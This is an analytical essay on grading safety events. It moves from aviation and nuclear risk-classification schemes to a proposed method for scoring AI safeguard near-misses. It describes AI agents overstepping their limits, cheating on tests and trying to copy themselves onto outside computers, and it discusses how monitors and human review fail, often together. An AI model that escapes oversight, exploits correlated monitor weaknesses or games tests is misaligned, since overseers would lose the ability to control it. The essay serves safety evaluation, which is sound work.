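Graders using older risk matrices usually assumed the worst foreseeable outcome. Almost any fault on an airliner could kill everyone aboard given enough further bad luck, so this assumption puts very different events in the same row. According to an edition of ICAO's safety manual quoted by Nisula, it is often hard to separate the worst credible case from one that depends on coincidence.

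An accident can be credible even if it is improbable. When a passenger smokes in a lavatory and the crew find only a cigarette end, the grader still has to imagine a fire. The grader accounts for the fire's low probability when answering the question about barriers, which include the smoking ban, the smoke detector, a fire-resistant waste container, an extinguisher and non-toxic cabin materials.

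The grader must also follow the event all the way to an accident. If mechanics leave tools inside an aircraft, the tools might damage a flight computer, and the pilots might lose control. The grader should grade that accident rather than stop at "the airline released an unfit aircraft".

Graders can disagree about which credible accident to choose. If another grader thought the fuel fire would probably have killed three or more people, the spill would score 102 instead of 21, with no change in the facts or the barriers.

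### Why the frequency of similar events stays out

The older matrices also had an axis for likelihood, with labels such as "remote" and "frequent". On one, the fuel spill scored 3B, meaning a remote chance of a hazardous outcome. Nisula objects that a single past event has no frequency. The grader has to ask how often "something similar" happens, and nobody has defined "similar". It could mean any fuel spill, only spills from an A310, or only spills at that airport in daylight while the aircraft was leaving its stand. The ARMS Working Group's *ARMS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* reports that analysts answered such questions differently, so their results were inconsistent.

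ERC avoids the problem because the grader takes the circumstances as they were. An ERC score is similar in this way to a conditional core damage probability, which also takes the initiating event as given. But the nuclear analysts scored the St. Lucie reactor partly as if it had been running, although it was shut down. An ERC grader would have treated it as shut down and given it a lower score.

An airline still needs to know whether fuel spills are becoming common. The working group wrote a separate procedure for recurring problems, called Safety Issue Risk Assessment. The analyst multiplies how often the trigger occurs by the chance that the barriers fail to keep the flight out of danger, and then by the chance that the crew fails to recover. In Nisula's example, the trigger occurs once in 100,000 flights, and the barriers and the crew's recovery each fail one time in ten, which gives one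 accident in 10 million flights. The analyst compares this rate with a limit for accidents of that severity.

In another of Nisula's examples, mechanics connect flight controls the wrong way round. The mechanics should test the controls afterwards, and the pilots should test them again before take-off. Nisula estimates that each check misses the error once in 100 times, but adds that the pilots' check may fail for the same reasons as the mechanics'. Both may see the controls move without noticing that the direction is wrong. Multiplying the two rates would therefore understate the chance that both checks miss the error.

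Some aviation methods include recurrence in an event's grade. The *Guide classification du risque des comptes-rendus d'événements de sécurité* (2022), from the French aviation safety authority DSAC, describes a Eurocontrol tool for air traffic control in which graders rate an event's severity and the chance that a similar one will happen again.

### The European scheme and its legal basis

European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires every report of an aviation safety event to include a risk classification. It also called for a common European method so that authorities could compare events from different countries. Regulation 2020/2034 defines that method, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), and Regulation 2021/2082 puts it into practice. National authorities have had to use it since 1 January 2023, but airlines and other organisations may choose their own method. According to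 DSAC, they must send a first score within 72 hours of learning of the event and revise it as their analysis progresses. The final analysis is due within three months.

The old labels ranked events badly. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) gives an example from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It is officially an accident when a vehicle hits a parked aircraft and causes substantial damage, but only a "serious incident" when two aircraft almost collide in flight, although the risk is greater.

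EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the text of the regulation, requires the grader to first pick the most likely type of accident from ten, including airborne collision, collision on a runway, terrain collision and fire. The grader then estimates how many people could have died, based mainly on the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated area. The accident type and this estimate together determine a letter.

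| Letter | Possible accident | Value if the accident happens |
|---|---|---|
| X | more than 100 deaths | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 deaths | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 deaths | 100,000 |
| I | one death, or substantial damage | 10,000 |
| E | injuries or minor damage only | 1,000 |

An A means the event could not have led to an accident. Some types of accident cannot receive the highest letters. Running off the runway can score no higher than S, and damage on the ground no higher than M.

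DSAC says the European method differs from ERC mainly in that the grader chooses the worst accident that could have followed. The regulation mixes the two approaches, since the grader chooses the *likely* type of accident and then the *worst likely* result. For the fuel spill, the grader would probably choose fire and, because an A310 can carry more than 100 passengers, the letter X. Nisula had rated the same fire major, not catastrophic.

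### Eight weighted barriers

The second half of a European score is a digit from 0 to 9 for the barriers. The regulation lists eight barriers in order, each with a fixed weight. The grader marks the barrier that stopped the event as "stopped" and each later barrier as "remaining", "failed" or "not applicable". For each "remaining" or "failed" mark, the grader also notes whether it is known or only assumed. Barriers before the one that stopped the event score nothing, because they did not prevent the accident.

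The grader then adds the weights of the barriers that stopped the event or remained. The digit is half of that sum, rounded up. A high digit means a wide margin, and 0 means the accident happened. Each step down in the digit multiplies the numerical value by ten, so X5 has a value of 10 and X1 a value of 100,000.

The table shows the score for a possible mid-air collision with more than 100 lives at risk, depending on which barrier stopped it and assuming all later barriers remained.

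| Barrier that stopped the event | Weight | Sum of weights | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | 17 | X9 | green |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | 12 | X6 | green |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | 10 | X5 | green |
| 4. People noticing the danger and acting | 2 | 7 | X4 | yellow |
| 5. Warning systems, and people obeying them | 3 | 5 | X3 | yellow |
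| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 2 | X1 | red |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 | 1 | X1 | red |

The eighth barrier, which also has a weight of 1, covers low-energy events, such as an aircraft rolling slowly off a taxiway. It does not apply to mid-air collisions.

The regulation gives providence, or luck, a weight of 1, so a collision avoided only by luck scores X1, one step from the X0 of an actual collision. The near-miss in EASA's comparison could therefore score 100,000 if it involved large airliners, and the damaged parked aircraft could score 10,000 at I0.

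Late recovery and providence get the same score. A pilot who swerves at the last second and a pilot who flies past another aircraft without ever seeing it both get X1. This is reasonable for deciding whether to investigate, since no one should rely on either. But X1 alone doesn't show whether a person or chance prevented the collision, so the score has to be reported with the marks on the individual barriers.

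The table also shows that warnings come late in the sequence. Even if a warning system works perfectly and the pilots obey it, the event is yellow. If there was also no chance of late recovery, the sum falls to 4 and the score becomes X2, which is red. The grades are this severe because an alarm sounds only when earlier barriers have failed, so an organisation that treats each alarm as proof of safety will find them harsh.

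### Two harmless events

Both of these events are invented. In each, nobody is hurt and nothing breaks.

A controller clears an airliner with 150 people aboard to climb to 21,000 feet. The pilot repeats the instruction as 22,000 feet, where another airliner is about to cross. Pilots repeat clearances so that controllers can catch such mistakes, and this controller corrects the number before the climb begins.

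The most credible accident is a mid-air collision, which is catastrophic. Four barriers remained: the controller's radar, an automatic conflict alert on the ground, the collision warnings in both cockpits and the pilots' own eyes. An ERC grader would therefore call the barriers effective and give a score of 50.

**The pass in cloud.** The pilot makes the same mistake, but another transmission hides it from the controller, and the airliner climbs. The other aircraft's transponder, the radio device that reports its height, has failed, so the controller's screen shows no height for it and the warning systems on the ground and in the cockpits do not react. The two aircraft pass 60 metres apart in thick cloud, and neither crew sees the other. Only chance keeps them apart, so the ERC score is 2,500.

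A European grader would mark the barriers as follows. The barriers before the stopping barrier earn nothing in either case.

| Barrier | Weight | Corrected clearance | Pass in cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 3 | stopped, 3 | failed, 0 |
| Noticing and acting | 2 | remaining, 2 | failed, 0 |
| Warning systems | 3 | remaining, 3 | failed, 0 |
| Late recovery | 1 | remaining, 1 | failed, 0 |
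| Protections, including providence | 1 | remaining, 1 | stopped, 1 |
| Sum | | 10 | 1 |
| Score | | X5, green | X1, red |
| Numerical value | | 10 | 100,000 |

The pass in cloud scores 50 times as high as the corrected clearance under ERC and 10,000 times as high under the European scheme. Both methods rank the events in the same order, but the size of the gap in each depends on the scale its designers chose.

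The choice of scale matters when an organisation adds up its scores to see whether risk is rising, a use of ERC that ICAO recommends. Suppose an airline records 100 corrected clearances and one pass in cloud in a year. The next year it has no such pass, but its pilots report more willingly and recorded corrected clearances double. Its ERC total rises from 7,500 to 10,000, while its European total falls from 101,000 to 2,000. A manager who saw only one of these trends could draw the wrong conclusion, so any total should appear beside the number of events at each score.

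The grade also depends on what the grader checks. Suppose the other aircraft's transponder had already failed on the day of the corrected clearance, and nobody looked into it because the controller had caught the mistake. A grader might mark the warning systems "remaining, assumed", which gets the same 3 points as "remaining, known". A grader who found the failure would give the warning systems no points, making the sum 7 and the score X4, which is yellow. If the grader also decided that the controller could not have noticed the conflict without a height on the screen, the sum would be 5 and the score X3. The numerical value would then be 1,000, a hundred times that of the first grade, because one broken device disabled two barriers that the scheme lists separately.

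### Nine barriers for British near-collisions

The UK Airprox Board reviews reports of aircraft that came too close to each other. In every case, its members assess nine barriers against collision, including air traffic control, electronic warnings and the pilots' ability to see and avoid other aircraft. According to the Board's *Airprox barrier assessment*, a group of experienced pilots and controllers set each barrier's weight as a share of a notional 100 per cent success in avoiding collisions.

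The Board's weights depend on the airspace, while the European weights are the same everywhere. The Board gives see-and-avoid 5 per cent in controlled airspace, where controllers keep aircraft apart, and 20 per cent in uncontrolled Class G airspace, where pilots rely more on their own eyes. It stresses that its weights are opinions, not the result of a calculation.

The Board shows its assessment as a bar chart. The length of each bar shows the barrier's weight, and the colour shows how well it worked, from green for fully effective to red for ineffective. In 2016 a single black mark covered every barrier that was irrelevant or impossible to assess. From 2017 the Board separated "not present" from "not used". The distinction matters because better use of controllers might have helped a flight that didn't call an available controller, but not a flight that had none.

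In 2019 the Board began judging a barrier's availability separately from how well people used it. If only one of two aircraft carries a collision warning system, the barrier is only partly available, but it is still fully effective if the pilot who has the system sees the warning and turns away in time. Under the European scheme this warning would earn 3 points, and the missing equipment in the other aircraft would not affect the score. The Board's method is better for learning what to fix, while the European score is better for sorting many reports. The Board also warns against directly comparing its assessments from before and after these changes.

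### The limits that ICAO lists

ICAO's guide recommends ERC as simple and practical, but it lists several limits.

- An organisation must first develop a model of its own barriers. An airline can borrow from others, while a maintenance company or a control centre has to adapt the model to its work.
- The method applies only to events that have already happened, so it cannot assess a planned change.
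- It assumes a linear chain of causes, as the Swiss cheese model does.
- Nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and it has no custodian, because the working group no longer meets.
- Its designers did not intend it for any industry other than aviation.

According to the working group's FAQ, people can adapt the method's concepts to aviation organisations that don't fly and to "other types of risk". The FAQ also confirms that the group has finished its work, so anyone who adapts the matrix to another field can't rely on the group to check the result.

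The European scheme doesn't require users to have their own barrier model, but DSAC points out that it has a similar weakness. Its eight barriers are so general that a grader needs a detailed assessment of the organisation's actual barriers to mark them, and the method does not explain how to make one. DSAC also noted in 2022 that there was little experience of using the scheme.

The linear chain is the most fundamental limit on ICAO's list. According to ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026), which covers several methods of safety risk management, experts can usually predict how a jet engine will behave by following causes to effects. But in an airline's maintenance facility, people adapt to pressure and to each other, so the facility's behaviour may not follow from that of its parts. The overview recommends keeping the older methods and adding ones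 that study these interactions.

In the 2025 collision near Reagan airport, for example, a grader would mark the helicopter crew's visual separation from the airliner as a failed barrier, but that mark would not show how routine success had made the failure hard to notice. The same criticism applies to the event trees behind the nuclear scores, because ICAO's overview also lists a nuclear power plant as an example of a complex system.

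### What is lost without probabilities

Analysts can roughly check nuclear scores by comparing their total with the number of accidents, but they can't check ERC scores this way because a score such as 2,500 has no unit.

The European values look more like probabilities, but graders should read them only as a way to rank events. Dividing X1 by X0 gives one in ten, as if one lucky escape in ten ended in a collision, and dividing X5 by X0 gives one in 100,000. These ratios follow from the tenfold steps of the scale, and the regulation cites no failure rates to support them.

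On a scale with tenfold steps, adding the barriers' weights is roughly the same as multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the barriers fail independently. The nuclear models have a term for failures with a common cause, but neither aviation method does, so the grader has to look for shared weaknesses, like the transponder, before marking the barriers.

An aviation grader also has nowhere to enter how long a barrier was out of order, whereas a nuclear analyst can record whether a warning system failed for four minutes or four months. A European grader also doesn't adjust a barrier's weight for its condition. If the grader marks a warning system as remaining, it earns 3 points whether engineers test it every week or nobody has tested it for years. ERC gives the grader more freedom here, because the column depends on how strong the barriers were as well as how many remained.

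### What is gained in speed, and how far graders agree

An aviation grader can score an event on the day the report arrives and correct the score later. Even the NRC's rapid estimates depend on a model of the plant, but a grader with a list of barriers can score a kind of event that no model includes.

The barrier lists also make graders consider what people did. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 scored low because the plant's report included little about the operators' mistake. A grader using the European method has to mark procedures, awareness and the response to warnings, and would at least notice that the report gave no basis for those marks.

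Supporters of these methods claim that graders agree more than they did with the older matrices. Nisula says graders must still judge subjectively whether the event could have become an accident and how strong the remaining barriers were. ICAO considers the assessment of barriers "far less subjective" than a typical risk matrix, provided competent people make it. Chakib calls the European scheme less prone to bias than ERC. None of the three sources describes a trial in which several people graded the same events independently, so the extent of agreement is unknown.

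The scoring rules do show how much a disagreement can change a score. Two ERC graders who differ by one column will give scores that differ by a factor of two to five. In the European scheme, a dispute over one warning system can move an event's score by one or two digits, which changes its value by a factor of 10 or 100. Disputes over the operators' chances of recovery could change the early nuclear scores by just as much.

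The European score does less than its purpose suggests to distinguish between events that authorities already treat as serious. Werfelman reports that when EASA scored the airline accidents and serious incidents of 2017, 103 fell in the higher-risk group and only 11 in the lower. An event has usually passed most of its barriers by the time it counts as a serious incident. The score is likely to be more useful for the many less serious reports, where the safety margin varies more.

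DSAC recommends that the person who files a European score also record the type of accident they assumed and their assessment of each barrier. A reviewer can then dispute a particular assessment, such as one that assumed a transponder, instead of arguing about whether the event "felt" like an X3 or an X5.

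## Deciding whether an AI safeguard worked or luck did

AI developers cannot use either method as it stands. The nuclear method needs a model of the plant and failure rates for its parts, and few AI developers could supply an equivalent of either. The European scheme includes barriers specific to aviation, such as aircraft maintenance and pre-flight planning. In their October guidance, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses, but they list such scores as an area for future work.

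The procedure below combines parts of both methods. The table shows which steps come from regulators and which are adaptations for AI. Nobody has yet tested the combination by having several people grade the same events.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the end state. | Both methods |
| 2. List the barriers between the event and the end state. | Aviation's method, with a new list of barriers for AI |
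| 3. Give each barrier one of five markings. | Adapted from the European scheme and the UK Airprox Board |
| 4. Settle doubtful markings with four questions. | Adapted mainly from the nuclear rules on recovery credit |
| 5. Credit an untried barrier only at its tested reliability. | Adapted from the nuclear method's use of failure rates |
| 6. Look for shared causes and combine the failure rates. | The nuclear method, extended to barriers of different kinds |

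### Choosing the end state

An agent that oversteps its limits could go on to do many kinds of harm, and the grade depends on which one the grader has in mind. Loss of control is an obvious one, but definitions of it vary widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". An AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test arguably meets the first definition, because its user cannot reliably direct it, but not the second, because the user can easily regain control.

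The narrower definition suits grading better, because if cheating on a test counted as the end state, the grader would have to treat it as an accident with no margin left. The examples below use a concrete version of the narrower definition, in which the end state is an agent running on computers that its operator does not control and cannot switch off.

Some events need an end state other than escape from control. An agent that deletes a customer's records without leaving its own machine is still far from escaping, but the records are already lost. The grader should write down the end state before examining the barriers, because someone who chooses it afterwards can make almost any event look mild. If two end states are credible, the grader can score the event against both.

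### Seven barriers

| Barrier | What it does | When an event tries it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model inclined to stay within its instructions | The agent has a reason and an opportunity to overstep |
| Access limits | Withhold passwords, tools and data that the task does not need | The agent looks for something it should not have |
| Isolation | Separates the agent's machines from other systems | The agent tries to connect to the outside |
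| Monitoring | Detects forbidden behaviour and blocks it or raises an alarm | The agent does something the monitor should detect |
| Human review | Has a person approve an action or check the work | The action comes before a reviewer |
| Shutdown | Ends the agent's activity | A person or a program gives the order to stop |
| Outside defenders | Detect and block intruders at other organisations | The agent reaches another organisation's systems |

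Much of the list follows the agencies' guidance, which recommends that developers give agents only the access they need, restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. It also recommends that developers build ways to stop an agent quickly and expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a safety argument called a national security case. A developer that has one may already have a more specific list, since each claim in it would name something the grader can check.

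If a bank's security team blocks an agent that has escaped from an AI company, the block is a real barrier and keeps the event further from disaster. But the AI company deserves no credit for the block, because it did not build the bank's defences and may not have known about them. The grade should include those defences, and the report should also state what the grade would have been without them.

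### Five markings

The grader gives each barrier one of five markings, each of which determines the failure rate that goes into the score.

| Marking | Meaning | Failure rate for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Held when tried | The agent's action reached the barrier and the barrier stopped it | The rate found in tests |
| Failed | The action reached the barrier and got past it | 1 |
| Absent | The barrier did not exist, or someone had switched it off | 1 |
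| Not tried | The barrier was in place, but the event ended before reaching it | The rate found in tests, or 1 if nobody has tested it |
| Unknown | The evidence does not show which of the other markings applies | Score the event twice, with the best and the worst plausible marking |

An event is a safeguard success only if it tested a barrier and the barrier held. An untested barrier may be excellent, but the event provides no evidence of that. Suppose an agent tries to reach the internet and fails because the website it wants is down. The company's shutdown system may be sound, but it played no part in the outcome, so the company would be wrong to credit "multiple layers of protection" in a press release.

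The rule for untried barriers is stricter than the European scheme's because it gives no credit to an untested barrier. A monitor that missed 10 of 100 staged attempts gets a failure rate of 0.1. The rule gives the developer a reason to test barriers before an incident, which the agencies also recommend.

A barrier that held is still assigned a failure rate, because it might have failed. Nuclear analysts follow the same rule, which the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its staff, calls the "failure memory approach".

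Test results for AI barriers are scarce. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 published safety evaluations of agents and found that only 11 kept a scored record separating attempts that a barrier blocked from attempts that succeeded. Without that record, nobody can tell whether an agent avoided prohibited actions or was stopped from carrying them out. In one experiment Bouke describes, an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent, so something stopped it in about half the runs where it tried. In another, the agent tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in only 3. The two agents tried about equally often, but the barriers in the second experiment were much better.

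Incident reports have the same defect. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the agent's action took effect outside its permitted limits. The reports do not give the number of earlier attempts that barriers had blocked.

### Four questions for doubtful cases

Often a grader can see that something stopped the agent but not whether it deserves credit. Four questions help to decide.

A barrier counts as a safeguard only if someone intended it for this kind of event. Suppose an agent is partway through breaking into another company's computers when it uses up its computing budget and its run ends. The operator set the budget to control costs, and the next agent might work fast enough to finish the break-in within it, so this is a lucky escape, like the steel lining that happened to hold at Davis-Besse. The intention can be general. A firewall that blocks all unapproved connections counts,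 even if the engineers who installed it were thinking of human hackers.

**Did it act in time?** *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, treats a barrier's reliability and its response time as separate properties. A monitor that detects every escape but takes an hour to do so is perfectly reliable, yet too slow to stop an agent that can copy itself elsewhere in ten minutes. The grader should compare the time from the agent's action to the barrier's response with the time the agent needed for its next step. If the alarm sounded after the agent had finished, the monitor failed, even though it detected the event.

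When a monitor refers a doubtful action to a person, it can also be unclear whether the monitor or luck prevented harm. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of safeguards that check an agent's actions before they happen, Yang (2026) scored such referrals first as catches and then as misses. The change reversed five of the study's conclusions. A grader should count the monitor as having worked only if someone received the referral and stopped the action.

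Whether a safeguard would act again is hardest to judge when the safeguard is human review. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that review can exist in name only if the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A reviewer who approves 400 actions a day and stops one may have been alert or lucky. The developer can find out by mixing known bad actions into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

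If an engineer notices a strange log entry while looking for something else, the discovery is chance, because nobody had arranged for anyone to look. An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, makes the same distinction for AI errors in government work, between having a designed control that will catch the next error and relying on a person who happens to question it.

Companies' safety arguments sometimes assume that human oversight works. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this criticism of Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not cause severe harm by deceiving its overseers. The argument relied on oversight of AI systems being at least as strong as oversight of human employees, which the company had asserted but not demonstrated. Given only such an assertion, a grader would treat human review as untested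 and assign it a failure rate of 1.

The grader should check whether the safeguard depends on another barrier. A shutdown switch is useless if nobody knows there is a reason to press it. If only the monitor would have raised the alarm, the switch fails whenever the monitor does, so the grader should count them as one barrier. Similarly, if two monitors read the same log and the agent can alter it, the agent could defeat both by changing the log.

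### What does not count as a barrier

Luck does not count as a safeguard, because nobody put it in place. Examples include a website that was down, a password that had expired the day before for unrelated reasons, and a task that happened to end early.

An agent's own decision to stop does not count as a working safeguard either. Bouke's model distinguishes an agent that stops of its own accord from one that a barrier blocks. When an agent breaks into a system and then withdraws, its training has already failed to keep it within its limits. The withdrawal comes from that same training, so a grader who credits it is relying on a barrier that has just failed.

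Developers can make a model stop more dependably, and they can test whether it does. Bouke cites an experiment in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. When the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5 flag a task for a person instead, its cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent. A company that built such an option and measured its effect could credit it as part of training, at the measured rate.

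Of the three, lack of ability is the most tempting to count as a safeguard. An agent may try to copy itself to another computer and fail because it makes a mistake in the commands. The outcome is harmless, but the next model may not make the mistake. The harmless outcome at Davis-Besse in 1977 was misleading in the same way, because the reactor was running at low power.

A score that leaves out the agent's ability assumes that the agent would have kept trying and known how to proceed. It therefore estimates how likely the barriers were to let such an agent through, not how likely the end state was on that day. Developers sometimes have good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and the grader should report that evidence beside the score and name the model it covers.

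### What one success proves

Suppose a grader does not know whether a monitor is good, failing 1 per cent of the time, or poor, failing 50 per cent. The monitor then stops an agent. A good monitor would have done this with probability 0.99 and a poor one with probability 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2. If the grader thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, the chance that the monitor is good rises only from 50 to 66 per cent.

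A single failure is much stronger evidence. A poor monitor fails 50 times as often as a good one, so a failure reduces the chance that the monitor is good from 50 to about 2 per cent.

Another way to measure the weakness of a single success is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making the record surprising. If a barrier fails with probability *p* on each trial, it gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

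*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

One success is still barely consistent with a barrier that fails 19 times in 20, so the event itself cannot show that the barrier "would probably do so again", as the definition of a safeguard success requires. Evidence for that has to come from earlier tests or from knowing how the barrier works. For example, a machine with no network connection will block the next attempt to reach the internet as surely as the last, unless someone connects it.

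The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the true rate is probably lower. A grader who prefers a middle estimate should use one for every barrier and say so.

Attempts to get past a barrier count as separate trials only if they differ. If an agent sends the same forbidden request 40 times in a night and gets the same refusal, that is one trial. If it tries 40 different ways around the barrier and all of them fail, those are 40 trials and good evidence that the barrier works.

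Repeated attempts also increase the danger. If a barrier lets through 1 per cent of attempts and an agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Tested failure rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allowed. Bouke found that 79 of the 102 evaluations did not distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed.

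### Barriers that fail together

If three barriers each fail 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. If instead a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, that cause occurs with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each barrier also fails independently with a probability of about 0.09, so all three fail this way with a probability of about 0.09³ = 0.0007. The total probability that all three fail is then about 0.0107, or 1 in 93.

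| Share of failures with a common cause | All three barriers fail |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 500 |
| 10 per cent | about 1 in 93 |
| 50 per cent | about 1 in 20 |
| all | 1 in 10 |

Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness improves the 10 per cent case only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99. A fourth barrier that is no more reliable but does not share the weakness improves it to about 1 in 930.

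A failure in one barrier should also make a grader trust similar barriers less. In an NRC handbook example, a plant has three diesel generators and needs one. The chance of losing all three through failures with a shared cause is normally about 1 in 9,500, but it rises to about 1 in 260 once one generator has failed. Successful tests of the other two do not justify lowering that figure, because the generators would usually pass even if they were vulnerable to the same cause. In the invented plant described earlier, tracing a failure to a fault in one generator lowered the score, but according to the handbook, cases that justify such an exception are expected to be extremely rare.

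The NRC considers shared causes only within a group of similar components, but people grading AI near-misses must also look for them across different kinds of safeguards. The model that writes an agent's code may also have written the monitor's code, and one stolen password may give access to the logs, the firewall settings and the shutdown system. The external review of DeepMind's argument describes a circular dependence when AI systems help build the tools that later oversee them.

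### Evidence that AI safeguards share weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this problem for methods of making models behave well. They point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail at once in 1 of 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, and in 1 of 10 if they always failed together. They then checked seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail.

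The table shows five of the methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another AI. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.

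| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay for safety | safe | safe | safe | unclear | safe |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | fails | fails | fails | fails | safe |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | fails | fails | fails | safe | fails |
| AI systems collude | safe | fails | fails | fails | safe |
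| Narrow training on bad examples spreads to other behaviour | fails | fails | fails | fails | safe |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | fails | fails | fails | fails | safe |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over as intended | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

"Fails" means a non-negligible chance of failure, not certain failure. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three has closer to one barrier than three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and together leave only the last condition uncovered. Dung and Mai see this as a reason to study whether developers can combine them. The two methods missing from the table have fewer weaknesses, but they would greatly reduce performance or require a lot of human labour.

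The entries are the researchers' judgements, which they call highly exploratory, rather than measured failure rates. The researchers also left out monitoring, the barrier most likely to decide whether an AI near-miss was a success.

Yang measured how well such checks work together, using 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 per cent did, so when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. When a set of fixed rules was paired with one AI judge, 1.3 per cent got past both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

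All six pairs of the four main judges tended to fail together, including pairs of models from different companies. By Yang's measure, two judges gave only as much protection as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, whereas the rules combined with a judge gave about as much as two.

Improving a safeguard's own score did not necessarily help. Extra rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20 per cent, but the judges already caught every additional action that mattered. A grader should therefore check which actions a safeguard stops that the others miss. Yang's actions came from prepared collections, and nobody was adapting to the safeguards, so the rules and judges might not remain nearly independent against an agent looking for gaps.

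Judges may miss the same actions for at least two reasons. Some actions may be hard to judge, and Yang attributed between 32 and 62 per cent of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the measure used. Judges may also rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that models given the same faulty evidence can fail together, even if they were trained differently.

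Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write separate programs to one specification and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had five coding agents using 23 models write 48 versions, and again found many shared failures. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it.

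A grader should count two AI monitors as little more than one unless tests of both together show otherwise. The collider paper suggests making safeguards more independent by basing them on different measurements, technologies, signal paths and power supplies. The AI equivalent might be a network block, a monitor that reads the agent's actions, and a person who can see the affected system directly.

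### A worked example

In this invented event, a company has an agent fix a fault on a test machine. The agent finds an old password there, logs in to the company's cloud account and asks an outside provider for a new computer to run a copy of itself on. An automatic monitor blocks the request and suspends the agent. The end state to avoid is an agent running on computers that the company does not control and cannot switch off.

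| Barrier | Marking | Evidence | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | failed | The agent overstepped its task | 1 |
| Access limits | failed | The password should not have been there | 1 |
| Isolation | absent | The test machine had an open internet connection | 1 |
| Monitoring | held when tried | It missed 10 of 100 staged attempts | 0.1 |
| Human review | not tried | Staff read the logs the next morning, too late to help | 1 |
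| Shutdown | not tried | It worked in all 30 drills | 0.1 |
| Outside defenders | unknown | The provider has not described its checks | 1 at worst |

The score for this event is 0.1, because the shutdown system adds no protection beyond the monitor. In every drill, the monitor's alarm prompted the shutdown. If the monitor had missed the request, nobody would have known to stop the agent before the copy was running. Multiplying the failure rates would give 0.01, but that would wrongly count the shutdown system as a separate safeguard.

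The provider's checks are the main uncertainty. If the provider showed that its checks stop nine in ten such requests, and the checks did not share a weakness with the company's monitor, the score would be 0.01. The grader should report a range of 0.01 to 0.1 and say that a call to the provider might narrow it.

If someone had switched the monitor off for an update, an engineer checking an invoice might still have noticed the new computer on order and cancelled it. The outcome would be the same, and the company could truthfully say that its staff stopped the agent. But the score would be 1 unless the provider's checks would have worked, because the monitor was off and nobody had arranged for the engineer to look.

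The monitor's block is a safeguard success with a thin margin, and the engineer's discovery is a lucky escape. A grader without test figures could still separate the two using aviation's four columns. The grader would rate the blocked request "minimal", because only one dependable barrier remained, and the invoice "not effective". If the end state were a catastrophe, the blocked request would score 502 and the invoice 2,500.

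## Grading AI incidents of 2026

All the events graded here happened during testing or training of AI agents, not during customer use. For agents that broke out or attacked a system, the end state is the one from the worked example, an agent running on computers that its operator does not control and cannot switch off. For agents that sent false information to a public office, the end state is an official making a serious decision about somebody because of it. A numerical score would need a tested failure rate for each barrier, so these grades use aviation's four words for the barriers that remained: effective, limited, minimal and not effective.

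### The break-in at Hugging Face

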